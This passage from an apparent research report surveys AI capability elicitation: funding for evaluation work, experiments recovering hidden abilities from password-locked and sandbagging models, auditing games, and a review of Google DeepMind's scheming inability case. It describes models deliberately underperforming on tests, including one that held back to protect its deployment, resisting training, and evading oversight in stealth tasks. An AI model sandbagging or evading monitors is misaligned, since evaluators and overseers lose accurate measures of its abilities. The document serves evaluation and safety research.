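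The forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, person-months may be a poor measure of effort, because one expert can find in a day what ten beginners miss in a month. Apollo's complaint that evaluators cannot quantify their effort therefore applies to any forecast, as well as to claims about a strict upper bound. Second, someone could invent agent software that suddenly raises the score from 30% to 70%, in which case the earlier results would have been no guide.

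Thomas Kwa, who had just completed a trial period at METR and later worked there as an engineer, described two ways elicitation might work. In the first, it follows reliable trends. Better agent software brings diminishing returns, and a new version rarely doubles the performance of a well-tested model. In the second, different methods give very different results, a new one sometimes makes a model look ten times as capable, and a method that greatly improves one model's performance does nothing for another's. Kwa was optimistic that reality was closer to the first, but stressed that nobody knew. He thought researchers could find out by collecting data.

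The evidence at the time was mixed. The jump in GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score under Project Naptime resembles the unpredictable case Kwa described, but it is weak evidence about models that people have already tested well. Open Philanthropy cited two METR results in a list of earlier work. In the first, fine-tuning improved GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, while changes to the agent software made no statistically significant difference. In the second, changes to the agent software significantly improved o1-preview's performance. If the best method varies this much between models, evaluators can't reuse last year's approach and assume that little remains to be found.

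Kwa also gave a reason to fund the research even if it failed. Reliable trends would give evaluators an informal upper bound on the risk, while a failure to find them would be an "exciting" negative result because it would justify more caution in AI development. Another commenter agreed, and if the task was impossible, wanted to learn this soon enough to stop people from pretending they had it under control.

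This is a good argument for studying how predictable elicitation is, but its second half depends on how developers respond. A negative result reduces risk only if developers then slow down, add safeguards or find another safety argument. Apollo expected developers to contest inconvenient tests, and they could contest a negative result too.

Hobbhahn admitted that his argument for optimism was not "watertight". He thought much of the work was fairly simple experiments that many people had the skills to run, in parallel and with quick feedback. He compared the difficulty of building a robust science of evaluation to that of getting from the first transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, to GPT-3.5. That took a great deal of money and effort, but researchers mostly had to do more of what they were already doing. If he is right, extra funding should produce progress fairly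 reliably, which is an important part of the case that the field is underinvested. If Lucas is also right about the limits, funding would produce progress only up to a point.

### A field with too little money, or too much?

According to a count posted in October 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, about $19 million (68%) of the $28 million in grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for technical safety research that year went to evaluations and benchmarks. Interpretability, robustness and everything else shared the remaining $9 million or so. Some commenters said this was too much focus on evaluations.

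The count is evidence against the claim that evaluations as a whole were neglected, but it covers only one funder in one year, and the year was probably unusual. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents, and grants from that call would have inflated the 2024 share. The count also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own research.

According to Open Philanthropy, the British and American AI safety institutes used benchmarks funded through the 2023 call to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. These included Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology research skills. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, so part of the benchmark was nearly obsolete.

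The 68% figure doesn't show whether elicitation was neglected, because elicitation science is only one part of the evaluations category. If a tenth of the evaluation money went to elicitation, that would be $1.9 million, or about 7% of all the technical safety grants in the count. If half did, it would be $9.5 million, more than all the grants outside evaluations combined.

METR's funding raises the same difficulty. The Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding initiative, awarded METR roughly $17 million, nearly as much as the $19 million Open Philanthropy gave across all its evaluation grants in the count. METR designs tasks and tests new models, and it has also measured how much fine-tuning and agent software improve results. It is therefore one of the organizations most likely to do elicitation science, but the size of the award is not evidence of how much it did.

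### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Open Philanthropy's next call, in early 2025, featured elicitation more prominently. Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, lasting six months to two years, and accepted initial proposals until 1 April. It divided the work into three areas: harder benchmarks, the science of evaluation, and better access and infrastructure for outside evaluators. It set no budget for any area and expected most strong proposals to focus on one.

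The benchmark area addressed a different weakness from the one that worries elicitation researchers. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" serious risks, meaning tests hard enough that a high score would be convincing evidence of danger. It cited the researcher Luca Righetti, who had argued that existing tests were too easy. He thought that failing them showed a model was safe, but passing them did not show it was dangerous. Apollo worried that failing might not show safety, since a model may fail an easy test only because nobody prompted it well. The two concerns are compatible but call for different spending, because harder benchmarks make a pass more informative and better elicitation makes a failure more informative.

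They also overlap somewhat. Open Philanthropy noted that even ruling in a risk would probably take serious attempts to find the upper limit of a model's performance.

Elicitation science itself came under the second area, where Open Philanthropy set evaluators the goal of "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets". The budget condition makes the goal considerably less ambitious, because evaluators need to find only the best result that a given amount of money can buy, not a limit that no future technique could break. Several of Open Philanthropy's research questions follow from this goal.

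| Question in the 2025 call | What an answer would allow |
|---|---|
| How can evaluators measure the human effort that goes into prompts, tools and agent software? | They could state how hard they tried, which Apollo said nobody could do |
| How quickly do returns to each kind of enhancement diminish, and does this vary with a model's size and design? | They could forecast what a better-funded attacker would achieve |
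| Which advances in technique should lead developers to test a released model again? | Developers could retest when it matters, and not just on fixed dates |
| Can fine-tuning on examples reliably overcome weak elicitation and sandbagging? | Developers could put more trust in a low score after fine-tuning |
| Can tests on a jailbroken model give a reliable upper bound? | Outside evaluators might manage without a version that never refuses |

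Open Philanthropy took the fine-tuning question from a list of research priorities that the UK's AI Security Institute wrote for academic partners. A government tester and a major private funder therefore both regarded a main assumption behind inability arguments as unproven.

The call also suggested bounties for anyone who could beat the scores that companies report, which would be a fairly direct way to expose an elicitation gap. If an outsider raises a company's reported score from 30% to 45%, the gap was at least 15 percentage points. If nobody beats the score despite a large prize, it becomes more credible. However, some outsiders might prefer to keep their techniques secret, and few would have the access that company staff have.

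The third area was access, which matters to elicitation because evaluators can't fine-tune a model without permission. Open Philanthropy asked what different levels of access, from the public interface to a model's full weights, contribute to different tests. An answer would help evaluators argue for the access they need. It might also show that some requests aren't worth the security risk.

The call is good evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought was missing, but weaker evidence of what it spent money on, because it could have received many excellent benchmark proposals and no good ones on elicitation. A benchmark, which other people can use, is also easier to propose than an elicitation study, which might only find that an existing score was about right.

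### Grants from the AI companies' fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropic partners, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. In late 2024, the fund asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. In *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, named 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. They shared more than $5 million, or roughly half a million dollars each on average.

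The titles of the projects give a rough idea of the mix:

- Five concern benchmarks, evaluations or comparisons of how people perform with and without AI. SecureBio, for instance, would test whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm.
- Two look closer to elicitation. Faculty AI would automate the search for biosecurity risks in models, and FAR.AI would measure a "safety-adversary gap" in language models.
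- The other four deal with monitoring, the detection of biological threats, and the oversight or regulation of systems with many agents. Apollo's own grant was for monitors that detect scheming.

None of the titles mentions elicitation. A project on cyberattacks by AI agents would probably still involve a good deal of it, though the researchers might not study how well it worked. The Frontier Model Forum published no amounts for individual projects, so even counting every project that seems likely to involve elicitation would not show how much money went to it.

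Government budgets are also hard to divide between elicitation and other evaluation work. The AI Security Institute tested models before release, built Inspect (a free software framework for running evaluations), and listed elicitation among its research interests. All of this counts as evaluation spending.

The funding figures from this period don't separate elicitation science from building and running tests, but they make it hard to argue that funders ignored evaluations, at least in 2024. The list of questions that Open Philanthropy still considered open in 2025 is better evidence about elicitation, since it followed a year in which most of its recorded technical safety grants went to evaluations. Many of those questions did not obviously require large grants to answer. One study on Open Philanthropy's reading list locked a model's abilities behind a password and found that fine-tuning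 could recover them efficiently, which is the kind of simple experiment Hobbhahn had in mind.

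## Experiments on recovering hidden capabilities, 2024–2026

An evaluator who gets a low score usually cannot tell how much ability the test missed. In the password study on Open Philanthropy's reading list, researchers deliberately hid one of a model's abilities. Because they knew what the model could do, they could measure how much of that ability each elicitation method recovered. Several teams have since run similar experiments, and others have measured how much extra effort raises the scores of models whose abilities were not deliberately hidden. This work is the best available evidence of what spending on elicitation achieves.

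### Password-locked models

Researchers knew of too few natural cases in which a model had an ability but failed to show it to study the problem systematically. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) therefore created such cases in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote code about as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless it saw the password. The team then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the ceiling.

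Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem step by step. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a full solution. Training on one kind of maths problem also improved performance on the other kinds, even in models where each kind had its own password.

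The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the team used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the ceiling no matter how many answers they added. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakens a conclusion Anthropic had drawn about Claude 3, because the company had looked for weapons-related and hacking skills by fine-tuning the model on answers from an earlier Claude. If those answers were poor, the fine-tuned model may have performed below its actual ability.

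Evaluators who lack good examples can sometimes still recognise a good answer, so the team tried several forms of reinforcement learning. In one, the model wrote 640 answers and the team trained it on the best 64, then repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining errors in code. It did much worse on maths, because the locked model started out so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

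Given these results, fine-tuning will probably bring out an ability of this kind if someone can supply even a few correct answers. If the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would write the answers, evaluators have to use the less reliable method.

### How much further effort raised ordinary scores

METR (2024) tried in March 2024 to measure directly how far an ordinary model's score falls short of its ability when nobody has hidden anything, which experiments on password-locked models don't measure. It used 195 moderately easy tasks for AI agents, including fixing server faults, building a small website and answering hard science questions with a web browser.

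METR put the raw version of GPT-4, before any further training by OpenAI, in a simple program that let it run commands. This agent solved 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% with the same program. METR puts the gain at 26 percentage points before rounding, about as much as it got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

METR then spent what it called nontrivial effort on improving the agent, adding tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning, and adjusting the prompts. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at each step and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. That agent solved 38% of the tasks, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

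*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, credits METR with showing that differences in elicitation matter much more than differences between model versions. The March 2024 figures support only a weaker claim, that one company's post-training was worth about as much as one model generation.

These results are still encouraging for evaluators. Once OpenAI had competently trained the model to follow instructions and act as an agent, METR, a capable outside team, could find little more capability. An evaluator with the released model would have come reasonably close to METR's results, but would have been badly misled with only the raw model.

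METR listed reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It had dropped some kinds of task that an earlier agent had never succeeded at, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents, and it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and few of the tasks resembled dangerous ones. OpenAI had presumably already trained its model heavily on ordinary office and coding work, so more hidden capability may have remained in areas that the company had no commercial reason to improve. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain".

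### Elicitation without correct answers

Fine-tuning needs correct answers, which evaluators often don't have for dangerous tasks. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested a method that doesn't need them. They made small random changes to a model's weights and retested it. These changes should make an ordinary model perform worse, but if a model is deliberately underperforming, they may disrupt that behavior before they damage the ability itself.

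The team summarised the effect as an improvement ratio,

φ = *m*/*b*,

where *b* is the model's original score and *m* is the best score it reached with any amount of noise. For ordinary models the ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.14. For models that the researchers had told or trained to underperform, it ran from about 1.2 to above 10. Ratios slightly above 1 in ordinary models are unsurprising, because the team took the best result from about a hundred noise levels and five random draws, and some of those will come out high by luck. The largest ratios also sound more impressive than they are, since a score can only rise tenfold if it starts at 10% or lower.

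In one experiment, researchers asked Mistral Large to do its best on maths problems and never told it to underperform. While looking through some files, it found a note saying that its developer would not deploy it if it did too well. It then solved two thirds of 30 problems and wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might put its deployment at risk. Two versions of the model with added noise solved all 30 and didn't mention the note. Thirty problems is a small sample, and the researchers wrote the note themselves, but this comes closer than a password-locked model to a model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

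*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared methods for recovering hidden capabilities on the same models, including solved examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning on the task. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, as Jang, Falck and colleagues note in *Exploration Hacking* (2026). Tice and colleagues add that these methods also worked on models built to be harder to unlock than simple password-locked ones.

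A newer method works on the model's internal parts. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looks for the attention heads (components that control which earlier words a model draws on) that behave differently when a model underperforms. To find them, the researchers needed the same model in an honest state. They wrote the opening of the model's answer for it instead of using the password, since an evaluator who knew the password would not need elicitation. This brought back part of the hidden ability without training or examples.

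### The auditing games

In most of these experiments, the people testing a method knew which models had hidden capabilities. A real evaluator doesn't, and may waste effort on an honest model or clear a sandbagging one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested the methods blind. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, split into model builders and auditors. The builders prepared five models, of which two underperformed on at least one test and three were honest. The auditors had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To make this harder, the builders gave some of the models odd habits that didn't affect their scores, such as double negatives or sudden switches of language.

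In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes (simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity). They classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was underperforming on almost everything.

Prompting did most of the damage. The auditors expected a sandbagging model to improve more than an honest one when they changed its instructions. But honest models often improved just as much, sometimes in response to text that had nothing to do with the task, and different models responded to different prompts. The auditors also put a 95% probability on sandbagging by a model called Yew. Yew was the small model they were using as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. They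 had expected a larger model to do better and became suspicious when it didn't. (The rules rewarded confident verdicts, so the auditors probably overstated some of their probabilities.)

Probes would have done somewhat better. They correctly gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests. But some of the odd habits also raised the readings in honest models, and the auditors couldn't tell false positives from true ones, so they largely ignored the probes.

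In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test, they took one correct solution written by a stronger model, Claude, and fine-tuned the models on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores jumped, and the auditors identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one of the honest models. But they ran out of time before training on the hacking challenges, the only test on which the second sandbagger, Oak, was underperforming. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five.

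After the game, the team ran the missing experiment. Training Oak on one demonstration raised its score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points. On this evidence, single-example training recovered the hidden performance of both sandbagging models wherever they had been holding back. Training Oak on a different test did not change its hacking score, and training against refusals improved neither model.

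The method was less useful for telling which models had been sandbagging, because honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 points on hard science questions. On noughts and crosses, several models scored nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the example. Even Oak's 35-point gain is hard to interpret, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. The rest may be ability that nobody had hidden, or skill it picked up from the example.

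This matters less than it may seem for an inability argument, because the developer needs only an upper bound on the model's ability. The developer can report the score after training whether or not the model was holding back before. If training taught the model something new, the developer will overestimate the danger and may apply unnecessary safeguards. That can be expensive, but it is a safer error than missing the ability. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommended that developers train on the test task to remove possible sandbagging, and they expected reliable detection to take more research.

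The games are too few to estimate detection rates precisely. Two recoveries in two attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a method that works only 22% of the time.

### Models that resist training

A model could in theory defeat reinforcement learning by never trying its best strategy. To test whether this could happen in practice, Jang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to avoid good solutions on certain coding or biosecurity tasks. Some of these models still scored low after reinforcement learning that raised the unmodified model's scores. Models that were only instructed to underperform were less resistant to the training. In one coding experiment, such a model returned to its normal level within 100 training steps.

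Fine-tuning on good answers then recovered the ability even where reinforcement learning had failed. It took 10 steps on one set of biosecurity questions, about 60 on another, and 80 to 100 on a coding test. For the coding test, the team trained on a smaller model's answers after filtering out the poor ones. This qualifies the disappointing results with Llama 7B, because a weaker model's answers may be good enough if somebody can pick out the correct ones.

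Jang and colleagues describe this part of the work as a sense check, because evaluators worried about a dangerous ability will often lack complete correct answers. The team used 2,560 such answers for the biosecurity questions, but its other countermeasures needed none. A separate AI model given only the final answers could distinguish the resisting models from models that were simply weak, and adding noise temporarily raised coding scores, which revealed the resistance. The team found this encouraging but expected, since its models' private reasoning spelled out their plans to underperform.

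The same study found that frontier models can reason about holding back during training if they know enough about how the training works. The researchers thought current models mainly lacked the tendency to act on such reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore still has some value as a test, but developers have less reason to rely on it alone in future.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Results on models with a known hidden ability |
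|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Ordinary access | Misled the auditors of Taylor and colleagues, because honest models improved as much |
| Adding noise | Access to the weights | Full recovery in one experiment by Tice and colleagues, small gains in the auditing games |
| Probes | Access to internal activity | Pointed to one sandbagger, with false alarms on honest models |
| Reinforcement learning | Training access and a way to mark answers | Often worked for Greenblatt and colleagues, failed on some models built by Jang and colleagues |
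| Fine-tuning on other tasks | Training access and answers to those tasks | Worked if the model underperformed broadly, failed if it did so on one test |
| Fine-tuning on the task itself | Training access and at least one good answer | Recovered most or all of the ability in nearly every experiment |

### Whether planted failures resemble real ones

Almost all of these results come from models in which researchers deliberately installed the failure, and real failures might be harder to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password-locked model may follow one simple rule, whereas a real failure could depend on the model's situation in complicated ways. They had also just given their models extra training in the locked skill, so it may have been unusually easy to recover.

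They tested part of this concern on models with only 18 million parameters. Some models learned a skill first and the lock afterwards, while others trained with the lock from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to recover the skill, although the total was still small. This is mildly reassuring, but the toy task only involved applying simple functions to a row of four digits.

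Real sandbagging could also be easier to catch. The models in the auditing games had learned directly when to underperform and didn't have to reason about it, so the auditors found nothing in their written reasoning. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to reason about when and how to do it, and so leave traces. Taylor and colleagues thought their models fell between an honest model that testers had under-elicited and a model that was scheming. They also warned that a model with its own reasons to underperform might adapt when evaluators tried to draw out the hidden ability.

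Better evidence is that some results carried over badly from one artificial failure to another. When researchers told models to underperform, adding noise roughly doubled their scores. In the auditing games, where the builders had trained the models to underperform, the average improvement ratio from noise was only 1.09 on the affected tasks, compared with 1.04 on tasks where the models were performing normally. Training against refusals had recovered hidden abilities in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, but did nothing in the auditing games, perhaps because the earlier teams had used training material closer to the test. If a method's results change this much between two kinds of artificial failure, a developer has no good reason to assume that either result applies to a failure that arose naturally.

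Fine-tuning on the task itself is the exception so far, since it worked for several teams on different models. The ranking of methods therefore looks fairly dependable, although nobody can quantify how often the best one would miss a real hidden capability.

Password-locked models also represent only part of the elicitation gap. They are designed to contain abilities that the right prompt would release, so evaluators can't use them to measure what a model would achieve with better tools, better agent software or a larger budget.

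### Computation per attempt

In METR's 2024 experiment, agents stopped improving before they had used 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on a task. By 2026, some models were still finding new solutions after using a hundred times as many.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect for the UK AI Security Institute. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added the institute's earlier data on hacking tests. They gave the models far more tokens than usual, had them summarise earlier work when they ran out of space, and let them submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, they told the model whether each answer was correct. They deliberately kept these techniques simple, so a more determined evaluator would find gains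 at least as large.

The effect of a larger budget varied greatly between benchmarks. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
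| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached the budget limit. Their average gain was small, but the tested budget was less than one and a half times the usual one. Relative to the size of the budget increase, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath. This estimate is rough because the TerminalBench increase was so small. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because the team used only 12 of its questions and the models' gains differed widely.

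The hacking results matter most for safety decisions. On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models that the institute tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A developer that reported scores at that limit would have measured only what the models could do with that many tokens. An attacker who could pay for more should expect to do better.

Newer models also made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving as the budget grew. Evaluators who keep the same budget from year to year may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

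Some of the gain came from repeated guessing. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added about 15 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and about 8 without it. Which figure is more relevant depends on the threat. Someone breaking into a computer usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked, while someone following a model's instructions for a biological experiment may wait weeks and can't try hundreds of versions.

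Other studies suggest that the returns from larger budgets depend on both the task and the model. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), security agents solved more of the Cybench hacking challenges as their budgets rose, but more spending did not reliably help on a test of defensive work. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best defensive score and spent less than some of the other models. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found almost no benefit from raising the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million. One model in that study ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, apparently because it used them unproductively rather than because the budget was too small. When a larger budget doesn't improve scores, evaluators still have to find out whether the model has reached the limit of its ability or is using its budget poorly.

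### Better software and the limits of prediction

A bigger budget is the easiest kind of effort to measure, while changes to the software around a model are much harder to plan for. In its 2024 experiment, METR also ran GPT-4 in two publicly available agent designs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct. Both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic program with the same model, although that program could do little more than run commands. The ReAct version did very poorly until METR changed how it handled long outputs and commands that ran too long.

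METR concluded that small changes to prompts or agent software can easily make a model perform worse by accident. An evaluator who had tried only one of the public designs would have understated what GPT-4 could do.

Together with the institute's curves, this partly answers whether elicitation brings steady returns or sudden jumps, a question Thomas Kwa had hoped more data would settle. If evaluators keep the same software and only increase the budget, scores tend to rise fairly smoothly, at a rate they can measure. They have to keep measuring it because it differs between benchmarks and seems to change with each generation of models. A change of software can still produce a jump that no budget curve would have predicted. Project Naptime's software greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score, while METR's additions hardly helped GPT-4, and evaluators can't predict from either result what new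 software will do for the next model.

A developer could therefore forecast with some confidence what an attacker would achieve by spending ten times as much on a known method, but not what a new method would achieve.

The resources these experiments need vary just as much. The password-locked models were mostly small, and the auditors in the final game had 240 person-hours between them. That is little work for a result that gives every evaluator a reason to fine-tune on the test task, and it supports Marius Hobbhahn's view that simple experiments could take the field a long way. The institute's main experiment covered 398 tasks and needed nearly 24,000 runs, each with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens. Keeping the curves up to date would mean repeating much of that work for each new generation of models, so the expense is closer to a running cost than to a research grant.

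## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its outside review, 2025–2026

Experiments on planted failures show which elicitation methods work, but not how much a real safety argument would gain from them. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which Google DeepMind published in May 2025, gives some idea. In it, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a detailed attempt to refute the argument. They listed their objections separately, so we can ask what would fix each one.

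### The argument and its tests

Phuong and colleagues claimed that to do severe harm inside the company, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report on the model, describes stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness as the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting where the model runs. If severe harm requires both, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one.

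Phuong and colleagues based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. By their reasoning, an AI agent would need the same exceptional skill if the company watches its agents at least as closely as its staff and the agents resemble people in the relevant ways. For situational awareness, they appealed to agreement among experts.

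Google DeepMind tested stealth and situational awareness separately. In the five stealth tasks, the model gets a devious objective and has to achieve it without raising suspicion. In one, it handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by breaking the company's rules, as long as an overseer doesn't notice. In the eleven situational awareness tasks, the model usually has to realise that its own setup is blocking the task and change it. For example, it may have to turn off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email.

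*Gemini 2.5* reports results for a March 2025 preview version, which attempted each awareness task 50 times. It failed every attempt at eight of the eleven tasks, and its best result was 42%, on a task that required it to give itself access to more tools. The stealth results were less reassuring. The model rarely succeeded on three of the five tasks, but it succeeded about 44% of the time on one that involved sabotaging a person's decision and about 35% of the time on one that involved spotting a pattern in the oversight, rates comparable to human performance. The claim of inability therefore depended mostly on the awareness tests.

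No successes in 50 attempts gives 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 6%, but only for the same prompts and software. The elicitation consisted of repeated attempts and agent software that had the model reason in writing and reflect on its work. The technical report's account of these tests mentions no fine-tuning.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that better agent software, sandbagging or evaluation awareness could mean the model was more capable than its scores showed. They also warned that the tasks might be too hard or too specific, and that they had few human results for comparison. They still expected the case to hold for the near future, and limited it to "immediate successors" within four months.

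### What the reviewers found

The reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months on the review. They used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical engineering, to split the case into claims, arguments and evidence and then look for "defeaters", or reasons why a step might fail. A finished case should leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias towards its own argument.

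The reviewers had trouble establishing what the case covered. Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Phuong and colleagues also did not specify whether their claim applied only to the model or also to its tools, memory and monitors. "Internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

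The case was limited to four months but set no measurable conditions under which it would lapse. The reviewers thought such conditions were especially important because planning, creativity and an understanding of other people's beliefs make a model more useful as well as stealthier. Google DeepMind was therefore working to improve some of the abilities that the case relied on the model lacking.

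The reviewers' most direct objection was to the premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In each case, a single change got past ordinary controls without exceptional stealth, and the reviewers inferred that a misaligned model with similar access might not need much stealth either.

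These examples are weaker than they look. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that a bad change can get through, but not that a saboteur could get one through on purpose. The Société Générale case, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is more relevant because a trader at the French bank deliberately hid his bets. Still, the CrowdStrike outage, though accidental, is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind labelled its support for that claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy.

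The reviewers also asked how much more likely each test result would be if the model lacked the ability than if it had it. They thought the results moderately supported narrow claims, such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably lift the constraints in these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks depended on noticing that a configuration file needed changing, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They found only two of the five stealth tasks clearly informative, and two others were weak evidence against the company's claim.

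One of the reviewers' criticisms goes too far. They modeled the deployed system as eleven components and said the tests covered only the language model. But *Gemini 2.5* reports that the language model ran in agent software, so the tests covered at least a simple version of some other components. The tests did leave out some things a working agent might have, such as memory that builds up over many sessions.

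The review was also a single round of outside criticism. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company. Some of the documents they found missing may exist internally. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, and part of the criticism is that the case breaks the conventions of the notation used with Assurance 2.0.

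The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether Google DeepMind had used it for one, and it may have been only a research exercise. *Gemini 2.5* uses the test results to conclude that the model had not reached the company's threshold for this kind of risk, and refers to Phuong and colleagues for details. So the tests informed an official safety judgement. That judgement covered versions up to June, although the tested version dated from March. It is unclear whether the wider argument influenced any release.

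Google DeepMind appears not to have published a reply to the review, but it has kept stealth and situational awareness in its safety policy. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still called the company's approach to misalignment "exploratory". Its *Frontier Safety Framework* now includes a capability level for the two abilities, in a version the company dates to 17 April 2026, ten days before the review. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the level's definition vague and notes that it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

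### How much better elicitation would fix

The reviewers checked the argument step by step and listed 20 objections, half of which Google DeepMind had already raised. The table groups the objections by what would be needed to answer them. The grouping is this report's, not the reviewers', and a few objections could reasonably go in another row.

| What would answer the objection | Number | Examples |
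|---|---|---|
| Elicitation research | 3 | The model may have been sandbagging, or better agent software may raise its scores |
| Better test tasks | 5 | The awareness tasks are too similar, and the human results are few and noisy |
| Threat modelling and safety engineering | 10 | A model may do harm with only one of the two abilities, or act too fast for its overseers |
| Clearer disclosure by the company | 2 | The main claim is broader than the argument, and the company gives no evidence of how well its oversight works |

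The count understates the disclosure problem, because the reviewers raised most of their complaints about undefined terms and missing descriptions separately. It also understates the importance of elicitation, because it weights every objection equally. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, two of the reviewers and four others rated the severity of objections to a revised version of the case. Of the 11 they classed as objections to the inability argument, they rated three "high". Two of the three concern elicitation: a model might recognise the tests and change its behaviour, and tools, memory or better software might add stealth that the tested model lacked. The third is that the tests of both abilities use the same method, so one flaw could undermine both.

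Because both sets of tests share that method, needing to show that only one ability is missing offers less protection than it appears to. A model that deliberately fails the stealth tests could fail the awareness tests too. Better elicitation could therefore strengthen both parts of the evidence.

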